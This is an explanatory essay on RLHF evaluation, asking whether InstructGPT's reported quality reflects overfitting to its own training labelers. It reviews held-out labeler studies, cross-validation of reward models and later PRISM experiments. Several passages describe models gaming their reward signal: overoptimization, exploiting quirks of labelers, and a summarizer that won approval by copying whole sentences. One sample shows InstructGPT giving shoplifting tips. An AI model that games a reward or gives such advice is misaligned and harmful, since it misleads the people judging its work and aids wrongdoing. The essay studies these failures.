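# Agreement between training labelers and held-out labelers on RLHF model quality

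## How RLHF learns from labelers, and why the same labelers are doubtful judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers pay people, called labelers, to compare the outputs. A second model learns to predict the labelers' choices, and the developers adjust the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognize more easily than define, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. Often the same labelers also grade the finished model, so a high grade may mean that the model is good or only that it has learned those labelers' tastes. In 2022 OpenAI had its InstructGPT models graded by held-out labelers, who had supplied none of the training data. They preferred the models at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

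A language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next word across a vast body of text, tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through RLHF and related training, answers in two sentences. RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, the answer to a mathematics problem. Automatic checks capture a narrow kind of quality, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement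 Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, so helpfulness, tone and style still need a judge.

### From labelers to a trained model

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3, is a well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step procedure and a team of about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI.

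The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers that the labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts. This produced the supervised baseline, called the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model.

Next came comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts a labeler ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, and a ranking of that length yields between 6 and 36 pairs. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number, r(x, y). A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two such scores into a probability:

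P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair the quantity to minimize, the pairwise loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred output) − r(x, rejected output))

Suppose the reward model scores output A at 1.5 and output B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A about 73% of the time. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

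The same formula also converts labelers' choices into scores. If labelers choose outputs with a certain feature 73 times in 100 when all else is equal, the loss is lowest when that feature adds one point to the score, whether the feature is a correct fact or a numbered list. Liu and colleagues note that the formula assumes a single preference mechanism for everyone, although real labelers differ in expertise, attention and values. The reward model therefore learns a blend of the preferences of the people who happened to be in the pool.

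The last step, reinforcement learning, uses no new human judgments. The language model (the policy, in the vocabulary of the field) writes outputs for some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The quantity it maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the output's probability under the current policy, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the supervised baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An output that has become ten times as likely as it was under the baseline loses 2.3β from its score. The penalty guards against overoptimization, in which training to raise the reward model's score moves the policy so far from the baseline that people see lower quality in its outputs even as the score rises.

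Collecting comparisons has become more industrial since 2022, with companies buying them from vendors in weekly batches under long written instructions. Little of this is public. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. For the latest models, even the balance between judgments from humans and from other AI models is unknown.

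### Win rate, and the circle it closes

There is no answer key for a good letter or a good summary, so developers grade the trained model with more comparisons. A labeler sees the model's output beside a baseline's output for the same prompt and picks the better one. The share of comparisons the model wins is its win rate, and 50% means the labelers as a group favor neither. Ouyang and colleagues used their largest supervised model as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the models they compared. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons against this baseline.

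Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write the win rate as an average of P(y preferred to y₀ | x) over prompts x, the model's outputs y and the baseline's outputs y₀. An experimenter can choose the prompts, the model and the baseline, but the preference probability depends on who supplied the judgments and in what setting. Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation which respects both the preferences and the frequency of each prompt and output must be a win rate of this kind, up to a transformation that preserves the order of the probabilities. They also treat RLHF as maximizing a win rate in this family, with the log odds of preference in place of the probability. RLHF estimates those log odds with the Bradley–Terry formula and adds the penalty to the objective.

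So training increases an estimate of how often a particular group of labelers will prefer the policy's outputs, and a grade from that group measures nearly the same thing again. The grade is still useful because reinforcement learning can fail to increase the quantity it optimizes, and Zhang and Ranganath found that methods of this family often underperform for that reason. A high win rate among the training labelers is evidence that the optimization worked, but it doesn't show whether anyone else would agree with them.

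Researchers at OpenAI had seen the problem three years before InstructGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used choices by Scale AI labelers to train a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. To compare two summarizers, they had three labelers choose the better summary for each of 1,024 texts, under the same instructions as in training. They called using the same set of people for training and grading "perilous". They argued that such grading shows that the reward model and the policy have fitted the labelers' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the developers care about, and that training gives the model an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process. Their own summarizer gave them reason to worry, because it won approval largely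 by copying whole sentences.

Their agreement figures also support this, though less clearly. When two of the authors each picked the best of four outputs, they made the same choice 62% of the time for cheerful continuations and 61% for Reddit summaries. An author and a labeler agreed only 44% and 38% of the time, respectively, where chance would give 25%. Some of that gap may come from careless work and some from a different understanding of the task, but we can't tell how much from the percentages. The authors also checked their models by labeling outputs themselves, though developers aren't neutral judges of their own models either. They were uneasy about publishing most of those numbers, and they printed samples so that readers could judge.

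### New prompts, same people

A hypothetical case shows how much a mild preference among training labelers can affect the model. Suppose they slightly prefer answers that begin by restating the question, choosing them 73 times in 100 over answers that are otherwise just as good. The restatement is then worth one point of reward. Suppose also that people outside the group don't care about the restatement, and that one in five of the supervised baseline's answers includes it.

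Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that best trades score against penalty. It multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 0.1, the value they used for news articles, one extra point multiplies the odds of a restatement by e^10, or about 22,000, so practically every answer now opens with a restatement. Real training runs move toward this policy but don't reach it.

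Now the training labelers compare this policy with the baseline. In four out of five comparisons, only the policy's answer has the restatement, and it wins 73% of those. In the rest, both answers have it and the policy wins half. The policy's overall win rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 68%, even though its answers are no better than before. People without a preference for the restatement would choose the policy's answer 50% of the time. This is overfitting to labelers, a gain that comes from the training labelers' individual preferences and disappears when other people judge the answers.

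The usual guard against an inflated score is to test on examples kept out of training. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer supplied prompts for both training and testing. This guards against rewarding a model that has only learned good answers to particular prompts or the habits of particular customers. However, the contractors who produced the training data also carried out the main evaluations. In the made-up case, the model restates a new question about tax forms as it does any other, the labelers like the restatement as before, and the win rate is again 68%. Testing on new prompts shows only that the habit carries over to new subjects.

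A similar mistake is easier to see in medical research. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) imagine a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2, with ten recordings of each person. If the researchers shuffle the recordings and set some aside for the test, the program scores 100%, because it can recognize each person from other recordings at the same speed. If they set aside every recording of a person, accuracy falls to roughly 50%, no better than guessing. The effect is large in real data too. When Saeb and colleagues classified activities such as sitting and climbing stairs from the phone sensors of two people, the error rate was 2% with shuffled recordings and 27% with a split by person. Almost half of the clinical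 studies they reviewed had tested on shuffled recordings.

Language datasets also reflect who wrote them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) split three crowdsourced datasets so that some writers appeared only in the test set, then trained BERT, a standard language model of the time. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 writers, they tested five groups of five unseen writers, and accuracy on each group's questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half the cases, by up to 10 points on one and up to 5 on the other, which had 380 writers and some 400,000 examples. The OpenBookQA result does not seem to be due to harder questions, because when Geva and colleagues moved a small share of one prolific writer's questions into the training data, accuracy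 on the rest of that writer's questions rose by 10 to 20 points. They recommended having different people write the training and test sets.

How much of this carries over to RLHF is uncertain. Geva and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote the text themselves, and a person's style probably shows more in what they write than a labeler's taste shows in a list of choices. Their results also suggest that a larger and more varied pool of labelers helps. But the effect could be stronger in RLHF, because RLHF optimizes a policy to produce outputs that people like, and neither BERT nor the walking-speed program was trained to do that. Liu and colleagues explain that even when a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons people made, optimization can still concentrate on the outputs it overrates.

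Measuring the size of the effect therefore requires a direct test, in which people who had no part in training compare outputs from the same models on the same prompts. This would show whether they also prefer the trained model.

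## What InstructGPT's held-out labelers were asked and what they answered

Ouyang and colleagues had held-out labelers judge the InstructGPT models alongside GPT-3 and the supervised models, in what they call an initial study. The paper describes the study in a few sentences and one graph, so a reader has to reconstruct much of the design from the methods section, the appendices and OpenAI's announcement of the models.

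### Recruiting the two groups

Both groups came from Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers chose the training labelers with a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content. They ranked several outputs for each of a set of customer prompts, and they wrote answers to a few delicate prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers asked this because they wanted a team that could cover many such areas and could not legally hire by demographic group.

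The researchers scored each candidate's flags and rankings by how often they matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% for each. The soft cutoff for written answers was 6 out of 7, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively. People who passed therefore tended to judge outputs as the researchers did. The work probably brought their judgments even closer, because the researchers trained them for the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers kept the team to about 40 so that they could stay in close contact with people who did the task full time.

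The held-out labelers took no screening test. In this respect, the comparison is a harder test of the model than a random split of the screened team, in which everyone would have passed the same screening. If InstructGPT appealed mainly to people who judge as OpenAI's researchers do, an unscreened group should like it less. The difference would depend on how selective the screening was, and Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many candidates failed. If most passed, the two groups may have been much alike.

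It is also unclear how much guidance the held-out labelers received. OpenAI's announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), published five weeks before the paper, describes how researchers guided the training labelers through written instructions, comments on specific examples and informal conversations. The researchers don't report whether the held-out labelers had the same contact. If the held-out labelers could ask the researchers about hard cases, they were less independent of them than the term "held-out" suggests.

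### The judging task

A labeler saw a customer's prompt and several outputs. The labeler rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the outputs from best to worst and could mark two as tied. Ouyang and colleagues say all their labelers used this interface, presumably including the held-out group.

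The models came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The versions at each size were GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prefix prompting it to follow instructions, a supervised model, and two models trained with reinforcement learning. One of these also kept training on some of GPT-3's original training text, to limit losses on academic benchmarks. The name InstructGPT usually refers to that model, though the extra text made little difference to labelers' preferences. The baseline for every win rate was the largest supervised model.

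Customers wrote the test prompts, one set for early InstructGPT models and the other for GPT-3. The InstructGPT prompts read like instructions, such as a request for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career. GPT-3 works by continuing text, so a typical prompt for it is an unfinished list of baby names that begins with Alfred and Theo. Testing only on instructions would probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. A four-panel graph shows the win rates, with held-out labelers in the top row, training labelers in the bottom row, GPT-3 prompts on the left and InstructGPT prompts on the right. The left panels omit GPT-3 with its prefix because those prompts already suit GPT-3.

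Within each column of this graph, the labelers differ but the type of prompt is the same. How informative a match between the rows is depends on which models are being compared. Choosing between InstructGPT and GPT-3 is often easy. To illustrate the contrast, the researchers picked a French prompt that asks for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, and InstructGPT wrote a story. Nearly anyone would choose the story, so we learn little about two groups' individual preferences when they agree on such a pair.

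InstructGPT and the supervised baseline are more closely matched, since both were trained to answer. Comparing them also isolates the effect of the labelers' comparisons and the reinforcement learning. But the training labelers influenced the baseline too, because it imitates their answers and the researchers chose the final supervised models by reward-model score. If both models equally picked up a style that the training labelers liked, that style would give neither an advantage, whichever group did the judging. The win rate over the baseline can therefore reveal overfitting that reinforcement learning added, but not training labelers' preferences that the baseline had already picked up.

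### "About the same rate"

Ouyang and colleagues call the study "a preliminary experiment" and report that held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's "at about the same rate" as the training labelers. They add that the two groups had similar ranking preferences, and that all the InstructGPT models greatly outperformed GPT-3 according to the held-out group. They conclude that the models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers".

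OpenAI's announcement uses slightly weaker wording, saying that the result and a separate test of reward models on unfamiliar labelers suggest the models "haven't solely overfit". Both "simply" and "solely" allow for some overfitting. The two win rates could look about the same even if part of InstructGPT's advantage came from the training labelers' individual preferences. The researchers also call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

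The held-out win rates appear only as points on the graph, and the researchers give no estimate of the difference between the groups, so it is hard to say how close the rates were. The percentages usually quoted from the paper almost certainly come from the training labelers. These are the largest InstructGPT model's win rates of 85 ± 3% against GPT-3, 71 ± 4% against GPT-3 with a prefix, and 73.4 ± 2% against the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues don't say which group each figure comes from, but the training labelers carried out the main evaluations, and the researchers credit these results to "our labelers", while calling the other group "held-out" wherever it comes up.

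The 85% and 71% figures also come from direct comparisons of InstructGPT's output with GPT-3's. The graph instead shows each model's win rate against the supervised baseline. It shows whether held-out labelers placed InstructGPT well above GPT-3, but not how often they would have chosen it in a direct comparison, so it has no held-out figure equivalent to the 85%.

The appendix also plots the 1-to-7 ratings separately for each group of labelers, and these largely track the win rates. Results did not differ significantly on GPT-3 prompts, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on them.

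The held-out comparison also covers overfitting from model selection. The researchers tried several learning rates for reinforcement learning and kept the models with the highest human ratings. If the training labelers supplied those ratings, as they probably did, their tastes shaped InstructGPT twice, through the reward model and through the choice of which models to keep. Their tastes also slightly influenced the prefix used for the prompted GPT-3 baseline. Two authors each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and the researchers used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward model score. The held-out labelers test the combined result of all these choices.

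### Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness first in grading

While collecting training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were what the researchers really cared about.

The later instructions define each term with examples. A helpful answer is clear, responds to what the user meant to ask, and doesn't ramble or repeat information from the question. A truthful answer rejects false premises, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should not reply that the reason is unclear. A harmless answer gives no bad real-world advice and doesn't promote illegal activity. Labelers could favor an output that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and didn't concern a high-stakes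 matter such as medicine, law or a loan. For borderline cases, the instructions told them to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

One of the paper's sample prompts, which asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, illustrates the conflict. InstructGPT suggests switching bar codes and befriending an employee, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to prioritizing helpfulness in their training data. GPT-3 continues with similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT's answer is clearly better under the training instructions, since it does what the user asked, but a labeler following the final instructions has good reason to rank it below GPT-3's useless output.

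The training labelers' own grade is somewhat less circular than it looks, because the reward model learned from their helpfulness-first judgments and they then graded the policy by a different standard. A high win rate in the final evaluation means that the gains held under the new standard, at least on the prompts that customers sent. Those prompts probably included few cases like the grocery store. Labelers marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as involving sensitive content. Conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness may have been more common, but the researchers give no count.

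The change in instructions creates a small difference between the two groups. Both probably used the final instructions, though this is not explicit in the paper. But the training labelers had already practiced ranking outputs by the old helpfulness-first rule, and may have kept some of the habit. The held-out labelers, as far as anyone can tell from the paper, had no such practice. If they had liked InstructGPT less, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was the training labelers' individual preferences or their long practice with the old rule. This matters less because the two groups' rates were about the same. The two effects could have cancelled out, but only if they worked in opposite directions, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

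### Why the unscreened group may have agreed more

Training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and held-out labelers 77.3 ± 1.3%. Ouyang and colleagues call both rates quite high for such a complex task, and note that even the researchers in OpenAI's earlier summarization work agreed with one another only 73 ± 4% of the time. They don't comment on why held-out labelers agreed more often than training labelers. One might expect the opposite, since the training labelers had passed a test of agreement with the researchers and had received close guidance.

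The gap of 4.7 percentage points is larger than the stated margins would lead one to expect from chance, though those margins may not allow for how few people did the judging. In terms of individual choices it is modest. Suppose every comparison divides the labelers in the same proportion, with a share p on the majority side. Two labelers picked at random then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

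An agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to about 84% of labelers preferring the same output, and a rate of 77.3% to about 87%. A slightly easier set of comparisons would be enough to produce this difference.

The held-out labelers may well have had easier comparisons. Most of the training comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, which are often similar in quality. The final evaluation also included GPT-3, whose failures are easy to spot. If the researchers computed the training labelers' rate from training data and the held-out labelers' rate from the evaluation, the held-out group would agree more often even if both groups judged the same way. This is conjecture, because the paper doesn't identify the comparisons behind either rate.

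The instructions could have had a similar effect. The researchers rewrote confusing or inconsistent parts during the project. The training labelers' judgments from the whole period would therefore reflect several versions of the instructions, while the held-out labelers probably worked from one settled version.

Ties may also have affected the agreement rates. The interface encouraged labelers to mark outputs of similar quality as tied, and the researchers don't explain how they counted ties when computing agreement. If one labeler's tie and another's clear preference count as a disagreement, a group that uses ties sparingly will tend to have a higher agreement rate. Experienced labelers might use ties more freely than new ones.

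Screening could have made the training labelers either more alike or more varied. Testing for agreement with the researchers should make a team more uniform. But the researchers also wanted people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and a team whose members knew different areas, which could make it more varied. The held-out group may have been small or largely from one place, and a few people with similar backgrounds can easily agree with each other more than 40 people from several countries do.

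Another possible explanation is that the held-out labelers judged more superficially. People who lack training in a task may rely on whatever is easiest to see, such as length or a tidy layout, and two people who rely on the same cue will often make the same choice. The published figures don't favor this explanation over the others, but it is a reason not to treat the 77.3% agreement rate as a sign that the held-out labelers were better judges.

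### What the researchers did not report

Several basic facts about the experiment are missing from the paper and its appendices.

| | Training labelers | Held-out labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | about 40 | not reported |
| Comparisons per person in the evaluation | not reported | not reported |
| Onboarding and access to the chat room | yes | not reported |
| Win rates given as numbers | yes, by inference | none |
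| Agreement within the group | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Agreement with the other group | not reported | not reported |

Most surprisingly, Ouyang and colleagues do not report the number of held-out labelers, although five people and fifty would support very different conclusions. The number cannot be worked out from the acknowledgements, which name 39 labelers without dividing them into groups, and 39 is about the size of the training team alone. Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous survey about their backgrounds, but the results are not divided by group either, so the age, nationality and education of the held-out labelers are unknown.

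If the stated margins are 95% margins from the usual formula for independent observations, the agreement rates are based on about 3,400 pairs of judgments from training labelers and 4,000 from held-out labelers. These would be respectable totals, but we can't tell from them how many people made the judgments. The test set had 3,196 prompts, and the researchers don't report how many each group judged or whether both groups saw the same ones.

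How ties are counted affects win rates as well as agreement. If a labeler compares 100 pairs, prefers InstructGPT in 60, prefers the baseline in 20 and marks 20 as tied, the win rate is 75% with ties dropped, 70% with each tie counted as half a win, and 60% with ties counted as zero. The researchers dropped ties when they trained the reward model, but they don't state what they did in the evaluation. If one group of labelers marked ties more often than the other, the rule could make the two groups' win rates look closer together or further apart than they were.

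The most informative figure would have been how often the two groups agreed on the same comparisons, because groups can have similar win rates while making different choices. Suppose both groups judge the same 100 pairs, and each prefers InstructGPT in 73 and rejects it in 27. If they reject it in the same 27 pairs, they agree on all 100. If they reject it in 27 entirely different pairs, they agree on only 46.

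The agreement rates within each group offer a natural yardstick here. For any pair of outputs, let p be the share of training labelers who would prefer the first output and q the share of held-out labelers who would. If both groups judge the same pairs without ties, a little algebra gives

(agreement within training group + agreement within held-out group) / 2 − agreement across groups = average of (p − q)²

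The two published rates average about 75%. If a training labeler and a held-out labeler also agreed about 75% of the time, the two groups would have nearly the same preferences on each pair, as well as the same overall win rate. If they agreed 71% of the time, the average squared difference between the groups' preferences on a pair would be 0.04, or a typical gap of 20 percentage points. That substantial disagreement might not appear at all in a graph of win rates.

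Anyone with the individual judgments could compute this figure in minutes, provided the two groups judged some of the same comparisons. But in the checklist in the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues answer "No" when asked whether they included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results.

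## Testing reward models on labelers they never learned from

Two groups of labelers can produce the same win rate while disagreeing about individual outputs, and the held-out study does not report how often they disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues published a second test that comes closer to measuring this, although it examines the reward model rather than the finished policy. They trained reward models on the choices of some of their labelers, then checked how often each model predicted the choices of the others. A reward model that has learned the preferences of particular labelers should do worse on labelers outside its training data.

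### Leaving out one group at a time

The method is a form of cross-validation, which lets researchers test a model on unfamiliar data without permanently setting any data aside. They divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one, and test it on the part left out. They then start again with a new model and leave out a different part, until each part has been left out once. Usually each part is a random sample of examples. In cross-validation by person, all of one person's data goes into the same part, so the model is always tested on people whose data it wasn't trained on.

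Keeping a labeler's work together is especially important here because the comparisons came from rankings. In a ranking of nine outputs, each output appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed each ranking as a unit. If pairs from one ranking had ended up in both the training data and the test set, the measured accuracy would probably have been too high.

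The test had four steps:

1. The researchers divided the comparison data into five groups of labelers, with roughly the same amount of data in each. With about 40 labelers, the average group would have eight people, though a group of prolific labelers could be smaller.
2. They trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on four of the groups, using the same settings as for the reward model behind InstructGPT.
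3. They measured its accuracy, meaning the share of comparisons in which it gave the higher score to the output that the labeler preferred. They did this separately for labelers in the four training groups and for those in the fifth.
4. They repeated the procedure with each group left out in turn, using three random seeds so that luck in a single training run would matter less.

Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% for labelers in the group left out. The appendix lists both figures as validation accuracies, so the first presumably also comes from comparisons that the model had not trained on. The appendix also appears to swap two labels. It lists the higher figure as the "inter-group" accuracy, which would mean that the models predicted new labelers better than the ones they had learned from, but according to the main text, accuracy was lower for the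 group left out.

Some labelers' choices are easier to predict than others', perhaps because they work more carefully. Rotating the groups also keeps this from having much effect on the comparison, which a single split into two halves would not do. Every group counts toward both averages, so a group that is easy to predict raises both and leaves the difference between them about the same.

### What a gap of 2.8 points amounts to

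Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the models were 22.4 points above chance for familiar labelers and 19.6 points above it for unfamiliar ones. The gap of 2.8 points is an eighth of the accuracy above chance for familiar labelers. If the stated margins are 95% intervals, like the paper's error bars, and the two figures are independent, the gap has a margin of about one point, so it is small but probably real. That margin may be too narrow, because any two of the five training sets share three groups.

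Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on about as accurately as another labeler's choice would have, and were 3 percentage points less accurate for labelers they had not trained on. A reward model could in principle exceed 72.6% by always predicting the majority's choice, which is a less noisy guide than a single labeler's choice.

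The best possible accuracy depends on how disagreement is spread over the comparisons. Let d be the majority's lead in a comparison, so that d is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone agrees. Then

chance that two labelers agree = (1 + d²) / 2

accuracy of always predicting the majority = (1 + d) / 2

An agreement rate of 72.6% means that d² averages 0.452. The average of d must then lie between 0.452 and its square root, 0.672, so the best possible accuracy lies between 72.6% and about 84%. The lower figure applies if labelers are unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The higher one applies if they split 84 to 16 on every comparison. The InstructGPT reward models may therefore have been close to the best possible accuracy on familiar labelers, or as much as 11 points below it. This calculation also assumes that the agreement rate and the accuracies come from similar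 comparisons, which the paper doesn't confirm.

Suppose the training groups favor some feature 73% of the time and the held-out group is indifferent to it. When two outputs differ mainly in this feature, a reward model that has learned to favor it will agree with the training groups 73% of the time and with the held-out group 50% of the time. If about one comparison in eight were of this kind, the overall gap would be 2.8 points. But some of the gap may have nothing to do with preference, because labelers who worked at different stages of the project may have judged outputs from different models, under different versions of the instructions.

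The left-out labelers in this test were colleagues of the training labelers and had the same screening and guidance from OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion in the appendix to labelers "drawn from the same set as the training labelers". In this respect the test is easier than the one with the separate, unscreened held-out group. The individual comparisons were probably harder, since most were between outputs of supervised models, which lacked GPT-3's obvious failures. Because there was a gap even among such similar people, it is unclear how well a reward model would predict people who have much less in common with its training labelers.

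### Splits of summary labelers and PRISM participants

Later researchers could examine this with two public datasets that record who made each judgment. One comes from OpenAI's earlier work on summarization, in which labelers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The other, PRISM, contains feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries on 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Because the participants held these conversations themselves, data from a new participant has different prompts as well as different preferences.

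*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) split the people in each dataset into two equal halves, called seen and unseen. Each half had 20 labelers in the summary dataset and 643 participants in PRISM. The paper's personalized reward models also learn from a few choices by each unseen person, so the relevant result for overfitting to labelers comes from its ordinary pooled model, which learns one score for everyone and uses only the seen half. The paper also tested a ready-made reward model with no further training on either half. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the design, apparently with the same ready-made model.

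| Data | Study | Ready-made model: seen / unseen | Pooled model: seen / unseen | Extra gain for seen people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 100 examples per seen labeler | Bose and colleagues | 56.3% / 57.3% | 60.0% / 60.0% | 1.0 |
| Summaries, 150 examples | Bose and colleagues | 56.3% / 57.3% | 63.2% / 64.3% | −0.1 |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 58.8% / 57.3% | 64.0% / 61.0% | 1.5 |
| Summaries, 100 examples | Cai and colleagues | 62.6% / 62.6% | 67.8% / 67.8% | 0.0 |
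| Summaries, 150 examples | Cai and colleagues | 62.6% / 62.6% | 68.1% / 68.2% | −0.1 |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 59.5% / 59.5% | 64.3% / 64.2% | 0.1 |

Bose and colleagues found no gap between seen and unseen summary labelers, who did the same job for the same company, but a gap of 3 points between seen and unseen PRISM participants, who came from around the world. The ready-made model also did 1.5 points better on the seen half of PRISM, although it had learned from neither half. That part of the gap must come from which people and conversations landed in which half. The last column of the table corrects for this by comparing how much accuracy rose in each half. On PRISM it rose by 5.2 points for seen participants and 3.7 for unseen ones, which leaves 1.5 points that training could explain.

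When a pooled model learns from 643 people, each supplies on average about 0.16% of the training data, so the model has little opportunity to learn anyone's individual preferences. Bose and colleagues report averages over 20 random splits, which should nearly eliminate any difference between the halves in the ready-made model's scores. Cai and colleagues also used 20 splits, and both that difference and the pooled model's gap nearly vanished, so their result is the more convincing of the two for PRISM. The absolute scores are harder to compare, because the ready-made model scored about 5 to 6 points higher on the summary data in Cai and colleagues' tests. The teams presumably prepared the data differently.

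Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a larger part of a reward model on PRISM, using about 21,000 preference pairs from 1,113 participants. The model predicted the choices of 278 other participants with 64.0% accuracy, close to Cai and colleagues' 64.2% for unseen participants. Raj gives no comparable figure for the participants in the training data. The paper's 68.3% figure comes from a different set of pairs, so the difference from 64.0% doesn't measure overfitting to labelers. A much smaller model scored about 3 points lower on the same 278 participants, a difference about as large as the whole gap in the InstructGPT test.

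The InstructGPT gap may not have been a fluke. Bose and colleagues froze the ready-made model and trained only a final layer that weighs the features it already computes, and Cai and colleagues also used fixed features of this kind. OpenAI trained entire reward models on rankings for tens of thousands of prompts, so those models had more scope to learn what particular labelers liked.

The summary labelers may also be an unusually uniform group. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that each of the five labelers who contributed the most judgments matched the majority's choice between 81% and 87% of the time. These rates are inflated because each labeler's own vote counts toward the majority. If all five judged every pair, labelers choosing at random would match it 69% of the time. But Dong and colleagues take the high rates as a sign that personalization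 had little to offer. OpenAI had also worked closely with these labelers, and Ouyang and colleagues say they copied this practice for InstructGPT.

### When models learn the person

There is a precedent for these splits. In 2019, Geva and colleagues tested language-understanding models on questions by writers absent from the training data and found larger drops. Two of their other experiments help explain when such a drop is likely. In one, they added an identifier for the writer to each question. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, for example from 52.2% to 56.4% on the science questions in OpenBookQA, so information about the writer helped the model answer.

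In the other, they trained the model to identify a dataset's most prolific writers from the text alone. On OpenBookQA, where one person had written 24% of the questions, the model identified that person with an F1 score of 0.8. (F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect.) On the largest dataset, with 380 writers, it scored below 0.5 for each of the five most prolific. That dataset also showed the smallest drops in performance on unfamiliar writers.

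This suggests that the danger is greatest when a few people supply much of the data and leave recognizable traces in it. InstructGPT had about 40 labelers, which is fewer than the number of writers in any of the three datasets, and it is unknown how evenly they shared the work. Their traces should be fainter, though, because they mostly ranked text instead of writing it. Still, they wrote some of the prompts, and their rankings may have followed their habits closely enough for a model to learn those habits without identifying anyone.

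### A small gap between people who disagree

A pooled reward model can predict new people's choices as well as familiar people's even if tastes differ greatly. Bose and colleagues showed this with simulated users built from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models score eight answers to each prompt. Each simulated user combines the ten sets of scores with personal weights, and in the most varied condition each user's taste was close to that of a single reward model. The pooled model predicted 86.3% of choices by 1,000 seen users and 86.4% of choices by 1,000 unseen ones. Bose and colleagues' personalized model reached 94.3% for seen users and 93.3% for unseen ones. The users therefore had substantial individual differences that a model could learn, but the pooled model averaged them away and missed them equally for both groups.

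The gap therefore measures how much a model has learned about particular people, not how well it serves them. The small gap in the InstructGPT test is evidence that the reward model had mostly learned preferences common to the labelers. The labelers could still disagree about other things, and their 72.6% agreement rate suggests that they did.

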